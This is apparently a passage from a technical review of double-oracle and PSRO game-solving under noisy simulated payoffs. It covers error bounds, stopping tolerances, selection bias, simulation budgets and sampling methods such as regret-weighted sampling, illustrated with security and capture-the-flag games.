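| 5 | 4, 1, 3 | 4, 1, 3 | cover 1: 0.769, cover 3: 0.231 | strike 1: 0.231, strike 3: 0.769 | 2.31 | 2.31 | none | 3.69 |

The loop stops with a measured gap of 0, and the defender expects to lose at most 2.31. But no guard ever covers target 2, so an attacker who goes there gains 6. The attacker's mixture guarantees at least 2.31 in the true game, so the true gap is 6 − 2.31 = 3.69.

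Nothing in the output points to a problem. The run takes five rounds, the same as the run with correct payoffs, and every payoff in the final pools is right because the only wrong payoffs are for plans that never entered a pool.

Overestimates and underestimates of the attacker's payoffs therefore affect the loop differently. The attacker's oracle looks for plans with high estimated payoffs, so a plan that Â overrates is likely to enter the pool. This adds rounds, but the program can simulate the plan again and correct the error. A plan that Â underrates stays out, and a program that re-simulates only the plans in its pools will never correct the error. The effects are reversed for the defender's oracle, which looks for plans with low losses. An inspection plan whose losses Â overestimates may never enter the defender's pool.

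### Oracles that search the true game

In many programs, the oracles use more accurate payoffs than the table does. For instance, the attacker's oracle may solve an integer program with an exact formula while the table holds averages of a few simulation runs. Suppose the linear program uses the stored estimates, and each oracle searches the true game and returns a plan whose payoff is within β of the best response's. Let τ now be the largest error among entries whose row and column are both in the pools.

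The loop still ends, however bad the estimates are, because every round adds a new plan unless both replies are already in their pools.

A short proof, which doesn't come from a published paper, bounds the true gap at that point. The attacker's oracle returns a plan j′ that truly earns at least U(p) − β against p. Since j′ is in the pool, the table misstates its payoff against p by at most τ, and no plan in the pool has an estimated payoff above the pool's maximum. Therefore

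U(p) ≤ Σ_i p(i) A(i,j′) + β ≤ Σ_i p(i) Â(i,j′) + τ + β ≤ max_j Σ_i p(i) Â(i,j) + τ + β,

where the maximum is over the attacker's pool. The same steps for the defender's reply give

L(q) ≥ min_i Σ_j Â(i,j) q(j) − τ − β,

where the minimum is over the defender's pool. The difference between that maximum and that minimum is ε_solve, the gap that the solver leaves in the restricted game. Subtracting the second line from the first gives

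true gap ≤ ε_solve + 2τ + 2β.

If the oracles have different errors, their sum replaces 2β.

Published results cover parts of this bound. Dinh and colleagues prove that double oracle ends at an ε-equilibrium if every reply is within ε of the best, but they assume exact payoffs and an exact solution of each restricted game. An ε-equilibrium has a gap of at most 2ε, so their result matches the bound with τ and ε_solve equal to zero. Lanier and colleagues combine payoff errors with solver error, but only for a fixed set of plans, so their result does not cover an oracle that may miss a better plan.

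The bound also explains the run in which target 2 was never covered. Every entry in the final pools was correct, so τ = 0. But the attacker's oracle searched wrong estimates and returned a plan worth 2.31 when strike 2 was worth 6, which is an oracle error of 3.69 in the true game. The defender's oracle made no error, so the bound is 3.69, equal to the true gap.

If the table has the same wrong estimate but the oracles are accurate, the attacker's oracle finds in round 3 that strike 2 earns 6 and adds it to the pool. The table still lists its payoff as 1.5, so the linear program gives it no weight and returns the same mixtures in round 4. The attacker's oracle returns strike 2 again and the defender's reply is also already in its pool, so the loop stops. The true gap is 6 − 1.67 = 4.33, within the bound of 2 × 4.5 = 9.

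This gap is larger than in the run on stored estimates, but now the program can detect the error, because the oracle computes a value of 6 for a plan that the table lists at 1.5. A sensible program would compare these numbers whenever an oracle returns a plan from the pool, simulate the column again if they disagree, and continue. In this example, correcting the column leads to the true equilibrium. A program that checks only the gap between the oracles' values would repeat round 4 forever with a gap of 4.33.

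The bound depends only on the errors in the last round. Errors in earlier rounds can waste time by adding useless plans, but they don't affect the final guarantee if the program corrects the pool entries and checks both replies again before stopping. A user can therefore start with crude estimates. *Simulation-Free PSRO* keeps only a rough payoff matrix, built without dedicated simulations, and reports competitive results in much less time. For the comparison, however, it computed every method's final mixture as an equilibrium of that method's pool. The results therefore suggest that rough payoffs can lead to good pools, but not that rough payoffs are accurate enough to produce the final schedule.

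### A program with two kinds of oracle

The program in *Games Over Observation Spaces in Multi-Agent Capture the Flag* uses both arrangements. It estimates each payoff as the average number of captures in 20 simulated games. The attackers' oracle uses these averages to choose among three movement rules. The defenders' oracle, a neural network that decides what each defender can see, trains directly on the simulator.

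The street-map games have two attackers, so a game has between 0 and 2 captures and the standard error of a 20-game average is at most 0.22. It is probably much smaller, because the movement rules are random only when breaking ties. After the loop ends, the program simulates 100 games for every defender plan in the final mixture. This better estimates how well those plans do, but it doesn't find plans that the loop missed.

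The defenders' oracle has no general error bound, but its error can be estimated when training stops early, which happens if the average reward over 100 episodes rises above −0.15. The reward is at most minus the number of captures, so the average number of captures is then below 0.15. Captures can't be negative, so a better plan could reduce this average by at most about 0.15, and β is about 0.15 for that reply. This figure is slightly optimistic because training stops at the first 100-episode stretch that passes the threshold, which may have passed by luck.

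### Experiments with faulty payoffs and faulty oracles

Lanier and colleagues tracked solution quality through twelve rounds of a loop with noisy payoffs. Each player had 21 possible plans, and the pools grew from three plans to fourteen. Payoffs ranged from 0 to 1, and each simulated entry was an average of four runs with a standard error of 0.05. One version of the program simulated every entry in the pools. A second version simulated randomly chosen new entries amounting to 5% of the table in each round and filled in the rest with a single value.

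In a game where payoffs depended on a hidden quality of each plan, the larger of the two players' regrets after twelve rounds averaged 0.036 with full simulation and 0.113 with sparse simulation. In a Colonel Blotto game, the averages were 0.045 and 0.293. Both programs started with the same pools and used the same oracle, but the oracle responded to a different mixture in each program, so the pools grew apart. The regrets separated over the first four rounds, and full simulation kept the lower regret afterwards.

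These figures reflect both poorer pools and poorer mixtures over them. Some of the remaining regret with full simulation must also come from missing plans, since the Blotto equilibrium uses 12 of each player's 21 plans and the final pools contained only 14. The sparse version shows the effect of leaving most entries wrong, but the experiment didn't vary the noise in the simulated entries.

Wang, Aristi Reina and Papadaki tested errors in the oracles while keeping the payoffs exact. In Leduc poker, Virtual Double Oracle fell behind Online Double Oracle when the oracle found the exact best response and then, with probability 0.1 at each decision point, replaced the move with a random one. It also fell behind with a second faulty oracle, which found an exact best response to ten plans drawn from the opponent's mixture, and with both oracles on four-card Goofspiel. The researchers think Virtual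 Double Oracle gives too much weight to early, noisy replies.

They tested each kind of fault at only one level, so the results don't show how quickly the gap grows with the error. They state that their guarantees, which assume exact payoffs, don't cover noisy payoff estimates.

### New noise in every evaluation

Some programs rerun the simulation whenever they need a payoff. Â then changes from one calculation to the next, so the loop no longer has a fixed game to solve.

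An oracle that samples ten plans from the opponent's mixture, like the one just described, can make the stopping test go wrong. Suppose the program has reached the exact equilibrium of the four-target game, in which the defender covers target 1 with probability 0.625 and target 2 with probability 0.375. If the defender covers target 1 in k of the ten sampled plans, strike 1 earns an average of 10 − k against the sample and strike 2 earns 0.6k. The oracle returns the strike with the higher average. Against the full mixture both strikes earn 3.75, so whichever one the oracle returns is a best response.

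However, the payoff computed from the sample is wrong. The larger of 10 − k and 0.6k is at least 4 for every k, and its average is 4.74. The same calculation for the defender's oracle gives a lower bound that averages 2.76 and never exceeds 3.6. A program that takes its bounds from these samples will therefore measure a gap of at least 0.4, and about 2 on average, even at an exact equilibrium, so a gap test with a tolerance of 0.3 will never stop the loop.

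The program chooses a plan and estimates its payoff from the same noisy data, so it tends to choose a plan whose errors are favourable, which is a form of selection bias. *Estimating the Maximum Expected Value* (2013) describes the general result that the largest of several noisy averages is, on average, higher than the largest true mean.

The bias grows slowly with the number of plans. If n plans are equally good and their estimates have independent normal errors with standard error s, the largest estimate exceeds the true payoff by at most s√(2 ln n) on average. For the attacker in the capture-the-flag game, who has only three rules, the average excess is about 0.85s. In Wang, Liu and colleagues' largest games, each player has 9,880 plans. With a standard error of 0.2 (assumed for illustration, since the CAP-DO experiments used exact payoffs), the formula gives 0.2 × √(2 × 9.2) = 0.86,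 and the actual average excess is about 0.77. So no tolerance below 0.86 is safe, even if only one player's bound is biased. If both oracles choose among 9,880 equally good plans, the upper bound is too high and the lower bound too low, so the measured gap averages about 1.5 at an exact equilibrium.

The bias can also fill the pools with useless plans. Suppose that every true payoff in such a game is the same, so that any pair of strategies is an equilibrium. With exact payoffs, the gap is zero in the first round. With new noise in every round, each oracle returns a random plan. When each pool contains k plans, both replies are already in the pools with probability (k/9,880)², which is about 1 in 39,000 for k = 50. A program that stops only when both replies are already in the pools would run for roughly 600 unnecessary rounds on average.

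### Stopping too early

One remedy for selection bias is to choose the plan with one set of simulations and estimate its payoff with another. The second set gives an unbiased estimate of the chosen plan's payoff, but that plan may not be the best one, so the estimate tends to fall below U(p), the best plan's payoff. *Addressing Maximization Bias in Reinforcement Learning with Two-Sample Testing* (2022) describes this method, called the double estimator, and its tendency to underestimate the maximum.

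Underestimating U(p) is the more dangerous error for a stopping test. Suppose one of the 9,880 plans earns 0.5 more than all the others, and each plan's payoff is again estimated with a standard error of 0.2. The highest estimate among the other 9,879 will be about 0.77 too high, so the oracle finds the better plan only about one time in ten. The rest of the time, new simulations will correctly show that the chosen plan gains nothing, and the program may stop even though the attacker could gain 0.5. Here β is 0.5, and more runs on the chosen plan will not reduce it.

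Even when the oracles return the right plans, noise in the new estimates can end the loop early. If each bound has a standard error of 0.2, the measured gap between them has a standard error of about 0.28. If the true gap is 0.5 and the tolerance is 0.1, the measured gap falls within the tolerance about 8% of the time. Over ten such rounds, the chance of this happening at least once is about 56%.

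Keeping the best bounds from all rounds makes this worse, though it is useful with exact payoffs. The program keeps the lowest upper bound and the highest lower bound, so it favours rounds in which noise made the gap look small. If the true bounds stay the same for 50 rounds, the lowest of 50 noisy upper bounds is about 0.45 too low on average and the highest lower bound is about 0.45 too high, which makes the recorded gap about 0.9 too small. In the bigger-number game, where the true gap is 4 until the last round, the gap would appear to shrink steadily to about 3.1 even though the strategies had not improved.

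The bounds can also cross. At an exact equilibrium both true bounds equal the value of the game, so with unbiased estimates the measured upper bound falls below the measured lower bound about half the time. U(p) is never below L(q) in a fixed game, so crossed bounds prove that the payoffs contain errors. A gap that widens between rounds doesn't prove this, because it can widen even with exact payoffs.

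### How to set the stopping tolerance

The simplest protection against new noise is to store every estimate or fix the random seed for each pair of plans. The estimates are still wrong, but the bounds can't cross and the loop is sure to end. *Games Over Observation Spaces in Multi-Agent Capture the Flag* describes the stored matrix as optional and mainly a way to save time, but it also ensures that the loop ends.

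If the oracles also use the stored estimates, the true gap is at most ε + 2τ, so setting the tolerance ε far below 2τ lowers this bound very little. With τ = 0.2, a tolerance of 0.4 limits the true gap to 0.8, a tolerance of 0.04 to 0.44, and a tolerance of zero to 0.40. When rounds are slow, about a tenth of 2τ is a reasonable tolerance. If the payoffs had been uncertain by 1% in Jain and colleagues' checkpoint game on 50 nodes, the last third of the rounds would mostly have fitted the strategies to payoff errors. When rounds are fast, a smaller tolerance does no harm, but the user should still add 2τ to the measured gap before reporting it.

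If the oracles search the true game, the tolerance should be at least ε_solve + 2τ, with τ taken over the pool entries. When both replies are already in their pools, the gap between their true payoffs can't be larger than this, so the gap test must succeed. A user who wants a smaller gap should set a smaller tolerance and check whether both replies are in the pools. If they are and the gap is still too large, the error comes from the table or the solver, and the program should simulate the entries in the supports again or solve the restricted game more accurately instead of looking for new plans. Once the gap test succeeds, the true gap is at most the measured gap plus 2β.

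If the program has to draw new noise in every round, the tolerance depends on how it estimates the payoffs of the replies. If it reuses the simulations that chose the replies, the tolerance has to exceed the combined selection bias, which is up to 1.72 in the example with 9,880 plans per player. If it simulates the chosen replies again, the bias disappears and the tolerance can be much smaller, but the test needs a margin for the remaining noise.

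If the loop stops only when the measured gap plus two standard errors is within the tolerance, a single test wrongly accepts a gap just above the tolerance about 2% of the time. Over 50 rounds, the chance of at least one such mistake is about 68%. To keep the total chance below 5%, each test should allow a chance of only 0.1%, which requires a margin of about 3.1 standard errors, or 0.87 when the gap has a standard error of 0.28. A program that also uses earlier results to decide how many simulations to run needs intervals that remain valid when it does so, as Lanier and colleagues' do. In all of these tests, β still has to be added separately.

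*Maximin Action Identification* (2016) uses confidence intervals in a simpler problem, finding the single action that does best against the opponent's reply. Its algorithm keeps an interval for the payoff of each pair of actions and stops when the intervals show that one action is probably within a tolerance of the best. The tolerance can be zero only if the best action is strictly better than the next one. In a double-oracle loop, ties are normal because every plan in a player's support earns the same payoff at equilibrium, so a program with noisy payoffs needs a positive tolerance.

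The program should also require a minimum gain before it adds a plan. Dinh and colleagues use such a threshold to make fewer oracle calls, and it can also keep out plans that look good only because of noise. A threshold of α on accurately measured gains adds at most α to each oracle's error, so the true gap can grow by at most 2α. In the game where every payoff is the same, simulating each reply again and requiring a gain of more than three standard errors would almost always stop the loop in the first round instead of after about 600 rounds.

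## How many simulations are needed and which payoffs to simulate

Running a simulator more often reduces the sampling noise in its payoffs but not the modelling error. A user who wants a guarantee has to decide how many runs each payoff needs and which payoffs to simulate. Simulating the whole matrix accurately can take millions of runs. Many equilibria depend on only a small part of the matrix, but the user doesn't know which part before solving the game.

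### Simulating every payoff

Suppose each run returns a payoff between 0 and 1, and the runs for an entry are independent. By Hoeffding's inequality, the average of m runs differs from the simulator's long-run average by more than τ with probability at most 2e^(−2mτ²), so 738 runs are enough to estimate one entry to within 0.05 with 95% confidence.

A matrix with N entries offers N chances of a large error. The union bound limits the chance of at least one such error to the sum of the N separate chances. To keep the total below δ, the program allows each entry a failure probability of δ/N, which gives

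m = ln(2N/δ) / (2τ²) runs per entry.

For a 100 × 100 matrix with τ = 0.05 and δ = 0.05, this is 2,580 runs per entry and 25.8 million in total, which takes about ten months at one run per second. Apart from modelling error, the equilibrium of the estimated game then has a true gap of at most 2τ = 0.1 with 95% confidence.

Improving accuracy takes many more runs than improving confidence. Halving τ quadruples the number of runs, while cutting the failure probability from 0.05 to 0.005 raises it only from 2,580 to about 3,040 per entry. The number of entries also has little effect on the runs per entry. A 1,000 × 1,000 matrix needs about 3,500 runs per entry, but its million entries bring the total to 3.5 billion.

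Hoeffding's inequality uses only the range of the payoffs, so it allows for the worst case, in which every run returns 0 or 1. If the noise is normal with a known standard deviation of 0.1, 104 runs per entry are enough for the 100 × 100 matrix. Areyan Viqueria and colleagues tested how cautious such bounds are on 400 small random games. The bounds still met the guaranteed success rate when the calculated error was shrunk to 62.5% of its size, which suggests that about 40% of the runs would have been enough. They checked only pure equilibria, in which no player randomises.

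They also give a bound based on Rademacher averages, which measure how large the average payoffs become when the program gives each run a random plus or minus sign. This bound doesn't grow directly with the number of payoffs, and it works well when many payoffs rise and fall together, as they might with the weather. But its constants are larger, so at 90% confidence it can beat the Hoeffding bound only in games with more than about 50 million payoffs.

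### Why the total grows with the square of the pool

In double oracle, each new plan must be simulated against every plan in the opposing pool. If each player gains one plan per round, the round that brings each pool to k plans adds 2k − 1 payoff entries, for a total of k². At 2,580 simulation runs per entry, the hundredth round takes over 500,000 runs. Rounds 51 to 100 need three times as many runs as the first 50, although they make the same number of oracle calls. *Simulation-Free PSRO* gives a general formula, in which the latest round takes (M^N − (M − 1)^N) × K runs for N players with M plans each and K runs per entry.

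The user doesn't know at the start how large the pools will become, but N can be a generous guess because it enters the formula through a logarithm. Planning for 1,000 plans per player instead of 100 requires 36% more runs per entry. Even if N covers all 3 × 10^25 entries of Jain and colleagues' checkpoint game on 20 nodes, the formula gives only about 12,500 runs for each entry that the program uses. When N counts every entry that the program could have chosen and m is fixed in advance, the formula holds however the program chooses entries, even if it bases its choices on earlier results.

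### Stopping when the results look clear

The guarantee fails if the program also uses the results to decide how many runs an entry gets. Suppose it simulates an entry until the confidence interval excludes some value. As with repeated significance tests, each check is another chance for the interval to miss the true value. With normal noise, a 95% interval checked at ten evenly spaced times misses the true value at least once in about 19% of cases. If the program keeps checking forever, the interval is certain to miss at some point.

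A simple remedy is to fix the checking times in advance and divide δ among them. With twelve checks, the 100 × 100 matrix needs about 3,080 runs per entry instead of 2,580. If the program may stop after any run, the interval must be valid at every stopping time. One way to ensure this is to give the check after run m a failure probability of δ/(m(m + 1)), since these probabilities add up to δ. This takes about 6,060 runs per entry.

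Lanier and colleagues use a narrower interval. If the noise has standard deviation σ and each player has a separate payoff matrix, its half-width after m runs is

ζ(m) = σ √(2 [ln(4 n_D n_A/δ) + ln log₂(2m)] / m),

where n_D and n_A are the sizes of the two pools. The term ln log₂(2m) pays for the freedom to stop at any time, and it grows so slowly that it adds little. As printed, though, the formula is slightly too narrow. By the law of the iterated logarithm, that term needs a multiplier greater than 2 inside the square root, or the average will eventually cross the limit if the runs continue forever. The difference is probably negligible at a few hundred runs per entry.

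### Progressive sampling with pruning

Areyan Viqueria and colleagues reduce the number of runs by dropping payoffs that no longer matter. Their algorithm, progressive sampling with pruning, works as follows:

1. Mark every payoff as active. Choose a list of batch sizes, such as 100, 200, 400 and so on, and divide δ among the batches.
2. Draw a new batch of runs for every active payoff, and replace the old averages with the new ones.
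3. Calculate the error τ that holds for all active payoffs at once.
4. Stop if τ is small enough or the budget is used up. Return all the 2τ-equilibria of the estimated game.
5. Otherwise drop every payoff that cannot affect the answer, and go back to step 2 with the next batch size.

Since the batches double in size, the discarded ones together contain fewer runs than the last one.

The pruning rule in step 5 depends on the kind of equilibrium. For pure equilibria, the program drops a pair of plans once some player's estimated regret exceeds 2τ. If every estimate is within τ = 0.1 of the truth and a player appears to gain 0.25 by switching, the true gain is at least 0.05, so the pair can't be an equilibrium. For mixed equilibria, positive regret at one pair doesn't rule out either plan, because players may still mix those plans with others. The program then drops a plan only if another plan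 beats it by more than 2τ against every plan the opponent might use, and repeats the test on the plans that remain.

The rule for mixed equilibria can fail to remove anything, even in a simple security game. In the four-target game, strike 4 earns at most 2 and the equilibrium never uses it, but strike 1 does not always beat it because strike 1 earns 0 when the guard is at target 1. No single plan beats another in every case for either player, so the program would never drop a payoff, however many simulations it ran. A rule that also compared plans with mixtures could remove strike 4, since an attacker who plays strike 1 with probability 0.375 and strike 2 otherwise earns at least 3.75 against every guard post.

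Areyan Viqueria and colleagues tested pruning only for pure equilibria. They compared it with equal sampling of all payoffs on 200 random games, using the same total number of runs. In games with 8 or 24 payoffs, equal sampling was slightly better at high accuracy because there was little to prune. In games with 324 or 1,024 payoffs, pruning always gave a smaller error, and its advantage grew with game size.

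### Only deviations from the equilibrium matter

Pruning with a uniform guarantee makes the whole remaining matrix accurate, so any equilibrium of that matrix is approximately right. But a defender needs only one equilibrium, which can be checked with far fewer payoffs because, by the weighted error bounds, only the columns in the support of q and the rows in the support of p matter.

If the supports have sizes s_D and s_A, the columns contain n_D s_A entries and the rows contain n_A s_D. The s_D s_A entries where they cross appear in both counts, so the total is

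n_D s_A + n_A s_D − s_D s_A.

In a 21 × 21 game with supports of two plans each, the rows and columns of those plans contain 42 + 42 − 4 = 80 of the 441 entries, or 18%. With supports of twelve, they contain 252 + 252 − 144 = 360, or 82%. The saving therefore depends on the size of the supports as well as the size of the matrix. Lanier and colleagues derive this count and note that the principle behind it is long established.

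If the program has simulated all the relevant entries to within τ, the gap within the pools is at most 2τ plus the solver's own gap, however wrong the other entries are. The oracles must still search for better plans outside the pools.

The supports are unknown until the program solves the game, so it must find the relevant entries iteratively. It fills the missing entries with predictions, solves the matrix, simulates any missing entries in the rows and columns of the resulting supports, and solves again. It stops when every entry in the current supports' rows and columns has been simulated. Each round before that completes at least one more row or column, so there are at most n_D + n_A rounds. In the worst case, the program simulates the whole matrix, as it would have without this procedure.

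Bad predictions can add rounds but can't invalidate the final bound. When Lanier and colleagues filled each player's missing entries with the highest possible payoff, the solver kept selecting untested plans, and the program had to simulate 90% to 97% of the matrix before it could stop.

As the pools grow, most of the saving comes in late rounds. When each pool goes from 50 to 51 plans, the full matrix gains 101 entries. If each player's support still contains the same five plans, only ten of the new entries are relevant.

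Choosing the entries well doesn't reduce the number of runs that each one needs. For Lanier and colleagues' 21 × 21 games, where each run has noise of 0.1, their formula gives these totals for supports of two:

| Bound on each player's regret | Runs per entry | Runs for the 80 relevant entries | Runs for all 441 entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.48 | 4 | 320 | 1,764 |
| 0.25 | 16 | 1,280 | 7,056 |
| 0.10 | 101 | 8,080 | 44,541 |
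| 0.05 | 408 | 32,640 | 179,928 |

The actual regrets are much lower than these limits. With four runs for each of the 80 entries, the larger of the two players' regrets averaged 0.017, against 0.033 when the program simulated all 441. Simulating only 80 entries worked better because each payoff in this game is one number for the row times one number for the column. A model with that structure combines many noisy entries, so its predictions were more accurate than averages of four runs. In the Colonel Blotto game, which has no such simple structure, the average regret was 0.062 when the program simulated the 360 relevant entries and 0.043 when it simulated all of them.

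### Regret-weighted sampling

Even the relevant entries may cost too much in a game with a slow simulator. Lanier and colleagues' method, regret-weighted payoff sampling, starts with a fixed budget and spends it where an error would probably change the equilibrium most. In each round of the double-oracle loop it works as follows:

1. Describe every plan by a list of numbers, without running the simulator. For a policy, these can summarise the actions it takes in 32 test situations.
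2. Train three small neural networks to predict a payoff from the descriptions of the two plans. Each network trains on a different random resample of all the entries simulated so far, including those from earlier rounds. The average of the three is the prediction, and their disagreement σ̂(i,j) measures how uncertain it is.
3. Solve 32 random versions of the game. Each leaves out a fifth of the plans and draws the unsimulated payoffs at random around their predictions. Average each player's mixtures over the 32 solutions, then give a quarter of the weight to a uniform mixture. Call the results p̃ and q̃.
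4. Give every unsimulated entry the score p̃(i) q̃(j) σ̂(i,j).
5. Simulate the entry with the highest score, but with probability 0.15 simulate a random entry instead. Train the networks again after each third of the budget.
6. Fill the remaining entries with predictions and solve the game.

Suppose each player has 20 plans, and the 32 solutions give one defender plan an average probability of 0.3 and one attacker plan 0.2. After step 3 these become 0.2375 and 0.1625. If the networks disagree by 0.1 about the payoff for this pair, the score is about 0.0039. For a defender plan and an attacker plan that no solution uses, p̃ and q̃ are both 0.0125, so even a disagreement of 0.3 gives a score about 80 times lower.

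The method averages the defender's mixtures and the attacker's mixtures separately across solutions, then multiplies the two averages. If one solution pairs defender plan 1 with attacker plan 1 and another pairs plan 2 with plan 2, the product gives weight to all four combinations. Multiplying within each solution first and then averaging would give no weight to defender plan 1 against attacker plan 2, and the program needs that payoff to decide between the two solutions.

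The score still doesn't exactly match the set of relevant entries, because it is low when either plan has a small probability, and such entries show whether a player would gain by switching. Lanier and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest a score aimed directly at deviations as future work. They tested a score that adds the two players' weights instead of multiplying them, and it did slightly worse.

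The random choices in step 5 protect against policies that look equivalent but aren't. Suppose two attacker policies act identically in all 32 test situations but differently elsewhere. The program has simulated one of them many times and found it weak, so it predicts that the other is weak too, but the other would earn far more than anything else in the pool. Now imagine a second game in which the two policies really are equivalent. A deterministic rule that uses only the descriptions and past results will choose the same entries in both games until it simulates the untested policy. If the budget runs out before then, the rule returns the same answer in both games, and that answer is badly wrong in the first game.

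This protection made little difference on ordinary games. With enough budget to simulate 20% of the matrix, varying the probability of a random choice from 0 to 0.3 had almost no consistent effect. Simulating every relevant entry also removes the danger, because every attacker plan is then simulated against the defender's whole support.

### Results on synthetic games

Lanier and colleagues tested the method in the twelve-round loop described in the previous section. In every round the program could simulate about 5% of the current matrix, at four runs per entry, which added up to 256 runs over the whole loop. Simulating every entry took 784. The measure is again the larger of the two players' regrets in the full game, averaged over 16 random starts:

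| Method | Hidden-quality game | Colonel Blotto | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regret-weighted sampling | 0.024 | 0.082 | 256 |
| Minimum-regret-first search | 0.091 | 0.222 | 256 |
| Information-gain search | 0.113 | 0.276 | 256 |
| Random entries, one value for the rest | 0.113 | 0.293 | 256 |
| Progressive sampling | 0.223 | 0.627 | 256 |
| Every entry | 0.036 | 0.045 | 784 |

Minimum-regret-first search looks for a pair of plans from which neither player gains by switching, and simulates deviations from the most promising pair. Information-gain search simulates the pair expected to reveal the most about which pair has the lowest regret, where regret is the most either player could gain by switching.

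On the hidden-quality game, regret-weighted sampling did at least as well as full simulation while using a third as many runs, though its lead could be due to chance (p = 0.057). On Colonel Blotto, full simulation was clearly better, as expected, because the equilibrium depends on 82% of the matrix's entries.

In both games, the prediction model accounts for about 62% of the improvement over random sampling, and the score accounts for the other 38%. On the hidden-quality game, choosing entries at random but filling in the rest with the model's predictions lowered the regret from 0.113 to 0.058. Using the score to choose entries lowered it further to 0.024. A user who already stores old simulation results could get much of the benefit just by fitting a model to them.

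### Where other methods do as well or better

Regret-weighted sampling's advantage over minimum-regret-first search is less certain than it appears in the table. In a separate test with five random starts on the hidden-quality game, regret-weighted sampling scored 0.045 and minimum-regret-first search scored 0.053. When random numbers replaced the plan descriptions, regret-weighted sampling rose to 0.060, while minimum-regret-first search, which doesn't use descriptions, stayed at 0.053. Minimum-regret-first search is also stronger at small budgets on a fixed pool, because the prediction model then has no results from earlier rounds to learn from.

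Progressive sampling did badly in the table because its published schedule starts with 294 runs per entry, while the budget in the last round was enough for only four runs on each of ten entries. It caught up on fixed 21 × 21 pools when the budget was a hundred times the size of the matrix. On Colonel Blotto, its regret was 0.013, compared with 0.015 for regret-weighted sampling, and the difference was not statistically significant. Even at that budget, the original version of progressive sampling pruned nothing. A later version that prunes by regret removed 0.5% of the payoffs in the hidden-quality game and 6.1% in Colonel Blotto.

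The best use of extra runs depends on the budget. Lanier and colleagues replaced one source of error at a time with the truth and found that wrong predictions did most of the harm at small budgets, while noise did most of it at large ones. The change came before the budget reached 20% of the matrix on the hidden-quality game and near 40% on Colonel Blotto. Extra runs are better used to simulate new entries below that point and to repeat the relevant entries above it.

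### Results on cyber-defence simulators

Lanier and colleagues also tried the method on three simulators of network defence, with fixed pools of six or seven plans per player. The payoffs between the older plans were already known, so only the 11 or 13 entries involving a player's newest plan were left to simulate.

On CyGym, a simulator of attacks on a computer network, regret-weighted sampling needed to simulate only one entry to reach the lowest regret that any method achieved. Random sampling and minimum-regret-first search had to simulate most of the missing entries to reach the same regret. Choosing entries at random worked almost as well as regret-weighted sampling when the program kept the prediction model, so the model again mattered more than the score.

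The score mattered more on a new game in which the network consists of AI agents that the attacker tries to turn against their owners. The program needed one new entry to reach the lowest regret with the score and four without it. On the third simulator, Cyberwheel, all the methods that simulated new entries did about equally well, because the noise was larger than the differences between the plans.

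These tests provide little evidence about the neural networks or the descriptions of policies. The program described each plan only by a label, which lets a model learn how good a plan is on average but not how it resembles other plans. In the game with AI agents, the networks' predictions were worse than using a single average value, so the researchers replaced the networks with a simple model of row and column effects. The pools were also far smaller than those in which the number of simulations becomes a serious problem.

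### Sample sizes that depend on the matrix

The 1/τ² formula allows for the worst possible matrix, and some matrices need many fewer runs. Maiti, Jamieson and Ratliff (2023), in *Instance-dependent Sample Complexity Bounds for Zero-sum Matrix Games*, work out how many for games with two plans per player. They distinguish finding a pair of mixtures whose expected payoff is within ε of the value from finding an ε-equilibrium.

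For a matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d) whose only equilibrium is mixed, let D = a − b − c + d, and let Δ be the smallest difference between two entries in the same row or column. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the number of runs is

- min{1/ε², max{1/Δ², 1/(ε|D|)}} to get within ε of the value,
- min{1/ε², max{1/Δ², G²/(ε²D²)}} to find an ε-equilibrium.

G is the larger of two quantities, the smaller of the two differences within rows and the smaller of the two differences within columns. Maiti and colleagues prove that no method can improve on these rates by more than constant and logarithmic factors.

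In the game on targets 1 and 4, the rows are (0, 2) and (10, 0), so |D| = 12 and Δ = G = 2. For ε = 0.01, the rate is about 8 for getting within ε of the value and about 280 for finding an ε-equilibrium, compared with 1/ε² = 10,000.

The first task is easier because the errors in the two mixtures are multiplied together. If the defender's probability of covering target 1 and the attacker's probability of striking it are each off by 0.01, the expected payoff differs from the value by 0.01 × 0.01 × 12 = 0.0012. But an attacker who knows that the defender's probability of covering target 1 is 0.01 too low can strike it every time and gain an extra 0.1. A defender who expects a well-informed attacker therefore needs an ε-equilibrium, which takes more runs.

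Constants can cancel much of the theoretical saving. With noise of standard deviation 1 and 95% confidence, Maiti and colleagues' algorithm for approximating the value needs about 13,500 runs per entry in this game, while the worst-case formula needs about 461,000. Their algorithm for finding an ε-equilibrium uses a shortcut only if G is less than an eighth of |D|. Here G is a sixth of |D|, so the algorithm uses the worst-case number of runs.

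With more than two plans, the program must also identify which ones are in the support. For games in which one player has two plans and the other has n, this takes about 1/Δ_g² runs per entry, where Δ_g measures how much worse the best unused plan is than the plans in the support. If an unused plan is as good as those in the support, Δ_g is zero and the worst-case rate applies again. Such ties are likely in a security game with many similar targets or roads.

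### Recent work on noisy matrix games

Jiang and Zhang (2026), in *An LP-Based Approach for Bilinear Saddle Point Problem with Instance-dependent Guarantee*, extend the faster rate to matrices of any size, including those with several equilibria. Their algorithm solves a linear program on noisy samples and removes plans one at a time as long as the game's value hardly changes. It then solves further linear programs on the remaining plans, the support, as new samples arrive. The number of samples required grows roughly as 1/ε instead of 1/ε², multiplied by the number of entries and by constants that depend on the matrix.

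Their ε limits the bias of the answer, or how far it is from an equilibrium on average over many repetitions. A single answer can be further away, and Jiang and Zhang note that a guarantee for one answer would take several runs of the algorithm. The 1/ε² rate is therefore still safer to plan with for a defender who computes one schedule and uses it for a year.

In other work, a player learns during the contest itself instead of from a simulator. Zhang (2026), in *Polylogarithmic Nash Regret in Matrix Games with Bandit Feedback*, studies a player who sees only the opponent's choice and a noisy payoff in each round. The player's shortfall is how much less they earn in total than if they had earned the value of the game in every round. Zhang's algorithm keeps the expected shortfall after T rounds below a constant times (1 + ln T)², against any opponent and in any finite matrix game. The constant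 depends on the matrix and could be large.

Playing the equilibrium of the current estimates can do much worse. Zhang cites a 2025 proof by Maiti and others that the shortfall of this approach can grow as √T even when each player has only two plans. Zhang's algorithm makes small adjustments around an estimated equilibrium when the opponent favours some plans over others, and the gains offset the losses from learning. If the player can't see the opponent's choices, every algorithm has a shortfall that grows as √T on some game. This setting suits a defender who learns from real incidents, because the attacker decides which columns the defender observes. A user with a simulator picks both plans and can examine any entry.

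*Two-Player Zero-Sum Games with Bandit Feedback* (2025) drops pairs of plans as evidence against them builds up, much as progressive sampling does, but it looks only for pure equilibria, which most security games don't have.

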